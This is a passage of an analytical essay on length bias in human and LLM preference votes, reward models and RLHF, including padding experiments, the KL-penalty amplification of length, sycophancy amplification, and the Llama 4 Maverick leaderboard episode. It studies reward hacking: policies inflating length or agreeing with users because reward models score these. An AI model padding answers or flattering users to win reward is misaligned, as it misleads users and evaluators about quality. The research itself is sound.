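Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predict the votes. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a regression that does no better than guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, and a group of "surface" features scored slightly higher, at 0.588. But the surface group includes clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and completeness is part of the medical quality of an answer. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. The comparison therefore can't show how much length contributed by itself.

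### Length and catching errors

If longer answers also made errors harder to notice, voters would reward length even while trying to judge correctness. In a small experiment from March 2026, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (*Not Too Short, Not Too Long*) tested whether people noticed errors, but not which answers they preferred. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with a GPT-5 response of 42 to 150 words, and asked whether the response was correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had put an error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact.

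| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged the response correctly, with 95% intervals. People accepted most of the wrong responses that were short or long, but caught about half of the medium-length ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length may give readers enough structure without overwhelming them.

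The evidence for this is weak. The seven wrong responses were divided among three lengths, so each figure in the first row is based on only a few problems. The researchers didn't write the same response at several lengths, so the medium ones may just have contained more obvious errors. The intervals for short and medium responses also overlap.

The experiment gives no sign that long wrong responses fool people more than short ones, since the estimates are 31% and 25%. It shows more clearly that people often went along with wrong responses of any length. In the experiment described in the first section, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If many voters can't tell which answer is correct, they have to base their choice on something else, and length is easy to see.

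### What the votes cannot separate

Differences in quality could confound all these results, because models that write longer answers may also write better ones. A Bradley-Terry regression partly controls for this by giving each model its own score. If model A always writes more and is always better, its score accounts for the advantage. The length coefficient then depends on whether A does better than usual against B on prompts where A writes more than usual.

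But a model may write longer answers on its strongest subjects. Suppose model B always writes 400 tokens. On its strongest subjects, model A writes 600 tokens and wins 65% of comparisons because its answers are more accurate. On other subjects it writes 300 tokens and wins 45%. No voter in this example cares about length, yet the regression will give length a positive coefficient and fit the votes perfectly. More votes would make the coefficient more precise but would not move it toward zero.

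Refusals can also make users appear to prefer longer responses when they are voting for the more helpful one. A model that declines to answer usually does so in a sentence or two, and a user who wanted an answer will vote for the other model, whose response is usually longer.

The users also choose the prompts, so the results reflect the mixture of questions on each site. In Scale AI's data, most prompts were conversational and only 12.4% involved coding. Arena's comparisons within ordinary chats tend to involve longer and harder requests. Someone who asks for the capital of France and someone who asks for a business plan want answers of very different lengths, but an ordinary regression applies the same γ to both. A developer who applies an arena's coefficient to another product assumes that the product's users ask for similar things.

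The voters also differ between sites. About 89% of Scale AI's users had been to college and their median age was 31, while RSI Arena drew some of its voters from an AI conference. The direction of the length effect seems fairly stable across these groups, but there is little reason to expect its size to be stable.

In some datasets, length and quality are almost impossible to tell apart. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of outputs that its researchers had generated at different levels of quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The human judges chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but they could have been judging either quality or length. To separate the two, the researchers had to generate new outputs with the lengths reversed and ask the judges again.

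## Whether length bias is the same phenomenon as loudness bias

Length bias looks only partly like loudness bias. Raters may prefer a longer answer or a louder recording even when its content is no better. But an experimenter can match the loudness of two recordings without removing anything from either, whereas matching two answers for length usually means cutting something from one or adding something to the other. Padding an answer is much like turning up the volume of a recording, but adding information changes the answer's content.

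### Level and length compared

| Question | Playback level | Length of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can an experimenter change it without changing the content? | Yes, by multiplying every sample by one number | Only roughly, by padding or careful editing |
| Can the user reset it afterwards? | Yes, with the volume control | Partly, by skimming or asking again |
| Can more of it carry information? | Barely | Yes, but it doesn't have to |
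| Can there be too much of it? | Yes, above a preferred level | Probably, at a point that depends on the question |
| Do judges notice the difference? | Often not, if it is below about 1.5 to 2 dB in music | Yes, but they may not notice that the extra words are empty |

Lowering a recording by 6 dB and then raising it by 6 dB restores the original, apart from rounding errors. But an editor who cuts a 300-word answer to 150 words has to choose which words to remove, and nobody can recover them from the short version. Raising the gain also makes bass more prominent and faint sounds audible, but a listener can get the same sounds by turning up the quieter recording.

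The difference between loudness and length affects what a vote predicts about later use. Someone who picks the louder of two recordings and takes it home will set the volume to taste, so the advantage that won the vote disappears. Someone who picks the longer answer still has the longer answer, with any useful content it adds and any time it wastes. A reader can skim past padding, but can't get a missing warning from a short answer by skimming it.

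Whether longer text carries more information seems to depend on who wrote it. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) measured how well descriptions of 5,000 images singled out each image from the other 4,999, using a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Among human-written descriptions, longer ones were more specific. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions showed no such trend, and telling it to be as concise as possible made them slightly more specific. Treating length as a sign of informativeness may therefore be sensible when people read human writing but mislead them when they read a language model's.

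Listeners have a preferred level, about 65 dB in one of the studies described earlier, and the preference for longer answers also seems to have a limit. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and LLM judges on multilingual answers, both slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the gap in length but weakened once the gap passed 100 words. The paper suggests that very long answers may have contained gibberish, in which case the judges were reacting to that and not to length.

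A difference in length is easy to notice when one answer is twice as long as another, but a listener can easily miss a 1 dB difference in loudness. This visibility may strengthen length bias. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated responses either as text or as speech. Longer responses got higher ratings in both forms, but the effect was stronger in text (coefficients of 4.92 and 3.52, p = 0.045 for the difference), where people can see the length at a glance instead of having to sit through a long response. Since length still helped in speech, its appearance on the page can't be the whole explanation.

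### Three views of length

One view is that length is a spurious cue, so a correction can remove its entire effect on votes without losing anything of value. The best argument for this view is that people respond to length even when it doesn't help them, as they did with the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The view gains support if padded answers beat their originals, and loses it if longer answers still win after an editor has cut every sentence that adds nothing.

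Another view is that length is a legitimate part of quality and that the right length depends on the prompt. Some reward models are designed to learn the appropriate length for each prompt, which makes sense only if this view is at least partly right. If it is right, padding should not win votes, and added content should win them only where the question calls for it.

Evidence on how the effect of length varies with the prompt only partly supports the view that length is a legitimate part of quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses how people rated different responses to the same prompt. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, a bigger effect than that of relevance to the prompt (3.69 points). The effect of length grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial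 topics. Both results fit this view, because long prompts need fuller answers and controversial questions have more sides to cover. But on controversial topics the effect of relevance was 1.43 points smaller, as we would expect if raters relied on length when they found the substance hard to judge.

The remaining view is that longer answers contain both more padding and more content, and that both win votes. If so, padded answers should beat their originals at least some of the time, and informative answers should beat padded ones of the same length. The view would be wrong if either effect were close to zero. It is the easiest view to defend, but it isn't much use to an analyst until someone measures how much of the length effect comes from padding and how much from content.

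### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge sees in a response into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

Here x is the instruction and z is the response. D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the response, which depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the response one couldn't predict from the instruction. A model's win rate is the share of instructions on which its response has a higher Q than the baseline model's response. Length doesn't appear in the formula and can raise the win rate only by raising H.

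To test this, they used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as both writer and judge on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. They first tried to vary desirability while keeping entropy similar. GPT-4's ordinary answers beat answers it had deliberately made biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, but lost to answers it had deliberately made logical. They also pasted each ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answers lost to the originals.

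They then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16% of the time against ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 66%.

The copying result shows that this judge didn't simply count words. It also exposes a weakness in the theory. Hu and colleagues define desirability as independent of length, but they say the tripled answers lost because they were less consistent. Consistency is part of desirability, and the extra length reduced it. The formula also gives its two parts no weights, so we can't use it to work out what share of a win rate comes from each.

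In another test, GPT-4 wrote answers to the same instructions in five ranges of length. The win rates are against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length | Average length | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 words | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
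| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

From the first row to the last, the answers became about six times as long but their entropy rose by only 26%. The win rate peaked in the fourth row and then fell while entropy kept rising, so answers with more information didn't always win more votes. But the fall is less than two standard errors if we treat the two rows as independent, so chance could explain it.

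### Matching answers by length

Hu and colleagues used these answers to build AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each response with a GPT-4 answer in the same 200-word length range. For example, AdapAlpaca compares a 500-word response with a GPT-4 answer of 400 to 600 words instead of GPT-4's usual answer.

They also collected votes from 25 people in the tech industry with expertise in language models. The table shows how often these people preferred GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The third prompt asks for an answer that is detailed, relevant and logical.

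| Prompt | Win rate against the usual answer | Win rate against an answer in the same length range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

In every row, about half of the distance from 50% remains after matching on length. Some of the remainder may still be due to length, because the ranges are so wide that answers of 30 and 190 words count as matched. A concise answer is probably much shorter than the 146-word average of the baseline answers in its range.

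Matching answers by length also reduced the measured benefit of training on preferences. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 language model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers about 80 words longer and raised the largest model's win rate from 7.3% to 15.7% on AlpacaEval, but only from 10.9% to 17.9% on AdapAlpaca. In log-odds, which suit such low win rates better, 53% to 67% of the gain remained after matching, depending on model size.

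The experiment doesn't show that the other third to a half was length bias. The matched baseline answer has more information as well as more words, so matching removes the advantage of both. Turning up a quiet recording to match a loud one, by contrast, adds no content.

One of their examples suggests why matching answers by length can still help. The instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as judge preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. When both answers were long, GPT-4 and people agreed. The matched comparison is probably a better test of reasoning, but it no longer shows that the question needed only a brief answer.

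### Padding and truncation with LLM judges

Padding an answer is a more direct test because it ideally adds only words. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five LLM judges between April and June 2025, so the models are now old. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer under instructions to add no new facts, increasing the average length from 64 words to 178. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to about 40% of its length. An unbiased judge should call the padded pairs ties and prefer the complete answer to the truncated one.

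For padding, the table shows how many more times each judge chose the longer answer than the shorter one.

| Judge | Padding, plain prompt (of 50) | Padding, step-by-step prompt (of 50) | Truncation, complete answer chosen (of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +22 | +23 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +20 | +20 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12 | +16 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | −2 | +13 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | +3 | 25 |

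With the plain prompt, three judges clearly favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers by a net difference of only six pairs. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, both GPT-4o and Claude favoured longer answers. A judge's length preference can therefore change with the prompt.

The truncation results are reassuring but are weak evidence about bias, because a judge that looked only at length would also choose the complete answer every time. Soumik's own breakdown of the test predicts near-perfect scores for such a judge. The scores by themselves rule out only a judge that ignores both length and completeness. They don't establish Soumik's stronger conclusion, that the judges can recognise a complete answer and that length alone therefore can't explain their choices on the padded pairs.

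The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expansion" came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, which corrects the direction of the comparison, but those 16 pairs still don't compare an answer with a padded version of it. Even in the other pairs, elaboration without new facts can make an answer easier to follow.

### The same tests with people

There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose between a chatbot's answer and a padded or truncated version of it. This is surprising, because the test would be inexpensive and would bear directly on how to correct human votes. Three experiments come close.

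Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. They took ten reviews of submitted papers and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755 without improving them, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the lengthened version of one review.

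The lengthened reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a longer version is higher than one of an original 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. The effect was 0.58 points for ordinary reviewers and 0.39 for the more senior people who oversee them, so experience didn't remove it. Ratings of coverage rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the longer reviews covered nothing new.

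This is the best evidence that people reward padding, but each participant saw only one version. In a pairwise test, readers could notice that the longer review repeats itself. They might rate it lower for that, as GPT-4 did with the tripled answers, or take its length as a sign of effort. Some of the padding may have been mildly useful, since an abstract reminds the reader what the paper is about.

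Kapur and colleagues used pairwise comparisons. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite short image descriptions in two ways. One version used more words for the same content, such as describing three girls as "engaged in the activity of" playing a video game instead of just playing it. The other combined details from five people's descriptions. Thirty participants each made 30 choices, and when the two versions were matched for length, they preferred the informative one to the wordy one (p < 0.001).

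This counts against any claim that readers judge only by length. But because raters often use length as a shortcut, Kapur and colleagues had warned participants in the instructions that some long descriptions contain less information than shorter ones. The result therefore shows that people can tell information from padding when warned, but it doesn't show that ordinary voters do so.

The third experiment is the follow-up in *JudgmentBench*, in which lawyers compared answers to legal tasks. The researchers kept the better answer of each pair and had the model write a new version of the weaker, shorter one that reversed the length gap. For example, if the better answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new version had about 1,500. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs made 300 new comparisons, and the better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

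*JudgmentBench* splits the original lead with a simple model. Suppose that quality adds Q to the win rate and that being longer adds L, while being shorter subtracts L:

- Before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
- After: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the better answer's original lead is associated with length. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

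The estimate is probably too high as a measure of bias. It assumes the new version differs from the old one only in length, but the better answers were typically twice as long as the weakest ones, so the weakest answers had to triple in length. A language model that writes three times as much about a contract will probably make more points about it. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges this and doesn't call the 66% a bias.

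Another of its findings looks more like the result of a shortcut: the lawyers may have preferred the longer answer regardless of how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, the answer that was both better and longer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in length, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, where it was at least 962 words longer. If the lawyers had been rewarding extra content, it should probably have won noticeably more often when the gap was larger.

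Together, these experiments favour the mixture. Goldberg and colleagues' trial suggests that length can win votes even when it adds nothing, and Kapur and colleagues' experiment suggests that content matters too. Neither experiment measures how much of the length bias in ordinary votes comes from padding. An experimenter could estimate this by having people compare four versions of each answer: the original, a padded version, an informative version as long as the padded one, and the informative version edited down to the original length.

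### Compression as a closer parallel

Dynamic range compression is more like lengthening a response than gain is, because compression changes more than the recording's volume. Turning the volume back down doesn't restore drum hits that a limiter has flattened.

Audio researchers can separate the effect of loudness from the effect of compression. In Croghan's tests, moderately limited rock lost its advantage once the levels were equal. Lowering the gain removes the extra loudness without undoing the compression. Extra length can't be separated from the extra words in this way, because shortening a text changes its words.

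An experimenter can instead pad the shorter answer until the lengths match, which is the closest equivalent in text to turning up the volume. But padding can itself harm an answer, as the tripled answers show, so it may put the shorter answer at a disadvantage. A few decibels of gain don't harm a recording as long as the peaks stay below full scale.

Adding information to an answer is like adding a guitar part to a song, which makes the mix louder because there is more in it. Level matching turns the whole mix down slightly but keeps the guitar, so listeners can still decide whether they like it. Cutting a long answer to the length of its rival, however, may remove the added information.

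Compression can also make a recording more appealing. In Campbell and colleagues' test, where all versions had the same average level, listeners chose heavy compression of single instruments more often than chance. Matching the levels let them judge the compression separately from loudness. A length correction could do the same for text only if it distinguished informative words from padding, which a word count cannot do.

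## How reward models learn length and training enlarges it

A reward model is trained only to predict votes, and length helps it do so whenever longer responses win slightly more than half the time. The model has the whole response as input, so it could in principle distinguish informative words from padding, but its training doesn't require this. When a developer then trains a policy against the reward model's scores, a slight preference for length in the votes can make the policy's responses much longer.

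### From votes to a reward

A large dataset can provide strong evidence of even a small preference for length. Suppose raters choose a response that is 100 tokens longer than its rival 51.2% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, the longer response would win about 512 times instead of 500, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 comparisons, it would win about 51,200 times, which is about 7.6 standard deviations above an even split.

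Training with the Bradley-Terry loss builds this skew into the reward model's scores. When the longer response wins a comparison, the update pushes the network to score long responses higher, and when it loses, the update pushes the other way. These updates balance when the predicted win rate equals the actual one. A response with 100 extra tokens wins 51.2% of the time, and σ(0.05) is 0.512, so the balance is reached when the network adds 0.05 to the score for every 100 extra tokens. This lowers the average loss by only about 0.0003, from 0.6931 to 0.6928, but length is easy for a network to detect.

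A skew like this can arise even if only some raters favor long answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a reward model learns an average over the states that raters were in when they voted. If a quarter of the votes came from tired raters who picked the longer response 55% of the time, and the other raters had no preference, the longer response would get about 51.2% of all votes. Unlike random moods, working conditions that affect everyone in the same way would not average out. The paper is about emotional strain, not length, and it proposes a way to look for the effect but doesn't measure it, so tiredness is only a possible source of the skew.

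### From a reward to longer responses

Optimising the reward without limit can produce nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The training then maximises

average R − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the reward model's score, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to each response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the policy that maximises this objective:

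π ∝ π_ref exp(R/β)

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example, 100 extra tokens add 0.05 to R. With β = 0.05, they multiply a response's probability by e^(0.05/0.05), or 2.72. The raters favoured the longer response by odds of 1.05 to 1, and dividing by β raises those odds to the 20th power.

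Suppose also that the lengths of the reference policy's responses are roughly normal, with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. The reward per token divided by β is 0.0005/0.05 = 0.01, so for a response of L tokens the exponent becomes

−(L − 300)²/20,000 + 0.01L = −(L − 400)²/20,000 + constant

This is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of 400, so the average response is now a third longer. In general, the mean rises by the reward per token times the variance of the lengths, divided by β. Here the increase is 5/β tokens.

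| β | Factor for 100 extra tokens | Mean length | Wins against the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.05 | 305 | 50.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 350 | 50.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 400 | 51.2% |
| 0.02 | 12.2 | 550 | 53.1% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 800 | 56.2% |

The last column assumes that raters respond only to length, and exactly as the reward does. At β = 0.01, responses become more than two and a half times as long, but the raters whose votes caused this would choose them only 56% of the time.

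The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. As *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, multiplying every score by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce policies that write at very different lengths. The paper's training run used β = 0.02, so the smaller values in the table are not unusual, but that run used a reward model with a different scale from the one in the example.

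Real training also differs from the example in ways that limit the growth. A reward model may stop favouring extra length beyond a certain length, developers often cap the length of responses, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

### What decides whether length grows

Training can increase length only if the reference policy's responses already vary in length. If the standard deviation in the example were 50 tokens instead of 100, the mean length would rise by only 25 tokens at β = 0.05.

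Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When the penalty is strong, training changes any property of the responses by approximately that property's covariance with the reward, divided by β. The covariance is calculated across the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. In the example, the covariance between length and reward is 5, and dividing it by a β of 0.05 gives the rise of 100 tokens.

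This result doesn't depend on why length and reward are correlated. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, and the reward model scores only accuracy, the policy's responses will still get longer. Longer responses after training are therefore not enough to show that a reward model has a length bias.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws several ordinary responses to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. As they drew more responses, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher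 on average, and less common on the others.

Best-of-N would also lengthen the responses in the invented example. If only length affects the reward, keeping the highest-scoring of four responses gives an average of about 403 tokens, almost the same as training with β = 0.05. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so the result would be the same whether raters had favoured the longer response 51% or 90% of the time. The increase in length would be smaller if the reward also depended on other qualities.

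### The chain in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of length from preference data to the trained model on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers from the Stack Exchange websites, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write one helpful response and one unhelpful one. The researchers trained Llama 7B, a small model by today's standards, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

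| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
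| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length mattered most on WebGPT, even though its data was the least skewed. WebGPT's reward model had probably learned little else, since it picked the preferred response in new pairs only 61.5% of the time, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models' predictions never became confident for most of the training pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response.

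Balancing the data by length doesn't always stop a reward model from learning to favor longer responses. The researchers removed pairs from RLCD until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference, but the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the same step removed the positive correlation but left the reward model barely better than guessing.

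Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting responses into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each group. For WebGPT, they attributed 2% of the gain to something other than length, but this figure is unreliable because training lengthened the responses so much that few groups contained responses from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths before and after training overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

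For the test in the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula that scored responses highest at a chosen length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and lower if they were longer or shorter. Policies trained on this formula did about as well against the original model as policies trained on human or other preferences.

Training on length must have changed more than the length of the responses, perhaps by also making them more descriptive. The policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. A simple preference for longer text among the judges, which were language models standing in for people, doesn't explain that difference. The KL penalty seems to have helped, because without it the win rate fell from 56%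 to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

The experiments only partly support the prediction that a larger β limits the growth. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12, the mean length after training fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT but only from 257 to 250 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD. The formula describes an optimum that these short training runs probably didn't reach. Responses on Stack were also close to the maximum length from the start.

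### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since trained reward models on data selected to avoid a preference for long responses, and some now have a bias against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a longer version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long ones 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

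None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct solution when that solution was long. Testing it only with long correct solutions would have made it seem able to do maths. Several newer models, from families near the top of a leading benchmark, were instead more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long.

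A reader might also prefer 171 words to 477 for a school maths problem, so some penalty for the long version is reasonable. But a penalty large enough to rank a wrong solution first overcorrects. If the reward in the earlier example fell by 0.05 per 100 tokens instead of rising, the mean length would drop from 300 tokens to 200, and some of the lost text could be steps the reader needed. Fein and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so whether this happens in practice remains open.

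The same reward model can penalise length in one test and appear to favour it in another. On the varied responses of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the leading models. But these figures mix different prompts, and some prompts call for long answers. Training changes a policy's responses, not its prompts, so the correlation among responses to the same prompt better predicts how training will affect length. On open-ended prompts, with 64 candidate responses to each, the size of this correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that length now grows much less in training than it did then.

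Other features of presentation still affect the scores. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with that phrase added. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also had an effect of between 2% and 28%.

### What reward models memorise

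A reward model that seems to have learned when a short answer is better may only have memorised the short answers that won in its training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for this by training the same reward model on 25 selections of the data. Each pair of responses was in 20 of the selections and absent from the other five. If the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning after training on the pair, and 40% without it, the pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.5.

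They did this for two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. Community has about 137,000, and each pair comes from a single model. They then described the responses with 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, and looked at which ones predicted the memorisation scores.

The reward models could usually predict a preference for the longer or more complex response without having seen the pair, but they tended to predict a preference for the simpler one only after training on that pair. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs included some in which the winning response was a single word. Similarly, the models generalised well to preferences for responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

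Length bias is worse in training than it appears in the data because the reward model memorises exceptions to its general preference for longer responses. Those exceptions are little help when a policy writes new responses, so the reward model applies the general preference instead. A developer who checks the reward model on pairs it was trained on will see it handle the exceptions correctly and underestimate the bias.

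Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models also learned details of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, they associated the style of particular language models with winning, and memorised the cases in which a usually popular model lost. In Community, the pairs they had to memorise came disproportionately from people with at most a secondary education. The organisers had recruited nearly all of these people in a second wave, which was meant to include more people with that level of education. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the effect to the recruitment wave, because they found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics. But wave and education level overlap almost completely, so these data can hardly separate the two.

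The strongest predictor of whether a reward model ranked a training pair correctly was how clearly the person had preferred one response. The models became very confident on the clear cases they had trained on, but were little better on new ones. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even when the ranking is already right. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss on a pair from 0.13 to 0.02. The training objective for PRISM also included the strength of each preference, which probably strengthened the pattern, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not include it.

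These are associations, and each pair was missing from only five training runs, so the scores for single pairs are noisy. The main experiments used a very small language model, with about a billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick, and a model with nearly the same name took second place on LMArena's public leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first thought they were the same model, then noticed that Meta's announcement credited the leaderboard score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

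LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' answers, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

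Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta said it tries out many variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users reported to early problems with running the model.

Style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, a small drop compared with the gap between second and 32nd. Either the tuning also improved things that style control doesn't measure, such as tone or helpfulness, or the adjustment missed much of the effect of style. Emoji are unlikely to explain the gap, since LMArena's analysis that month found they had almost no effect on votes. The Decoder notes that score differences between models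 were often marginal, so the ranks also make the gap look larger than it was.

Meta has not explained how it tuned the experimental version, so the case doesn't show that a reward model caused the long answers. Choosing among variants can have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private models on LMArena in the month before the release. LMArena let some companies test models this way without publishing every score. If 27 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect this calculation.

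### Developers and record producers

Like a producer in the loudness war, Meta competed in side-by-side comparisons where presentation could win attention, and it had reason to expect rivals to use the same advantage. According to The Decoder, other AI developers probably also tune their models for the leaderboard.

The comparison fails first because the consequences differed. A producer who made a record too loud had to sell that record, and buyers of *Death Magnetic* heard the distortion. Meta entered one model and released another, so any harm the tuning did to the answers stayed out of the product. Meta mainly suffered damage to its reputation, and only once people noticed.

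Developers also have better evidence than record producers that their efforts work. Producers believed that louder records sold better, but sales figures give that belief little support. Developers on the leaderboard compete for votes directly, and training on data from the site can help them win. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement on the kinds of questions that the site's users ask.

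Unlike loudness on a record, which an engineer has to choose, the length of a model's answers can increase without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly. Extra length can also be useful in a way that extra loudness isn't, so some of the votes for the experimental Maverick may have been deserved.

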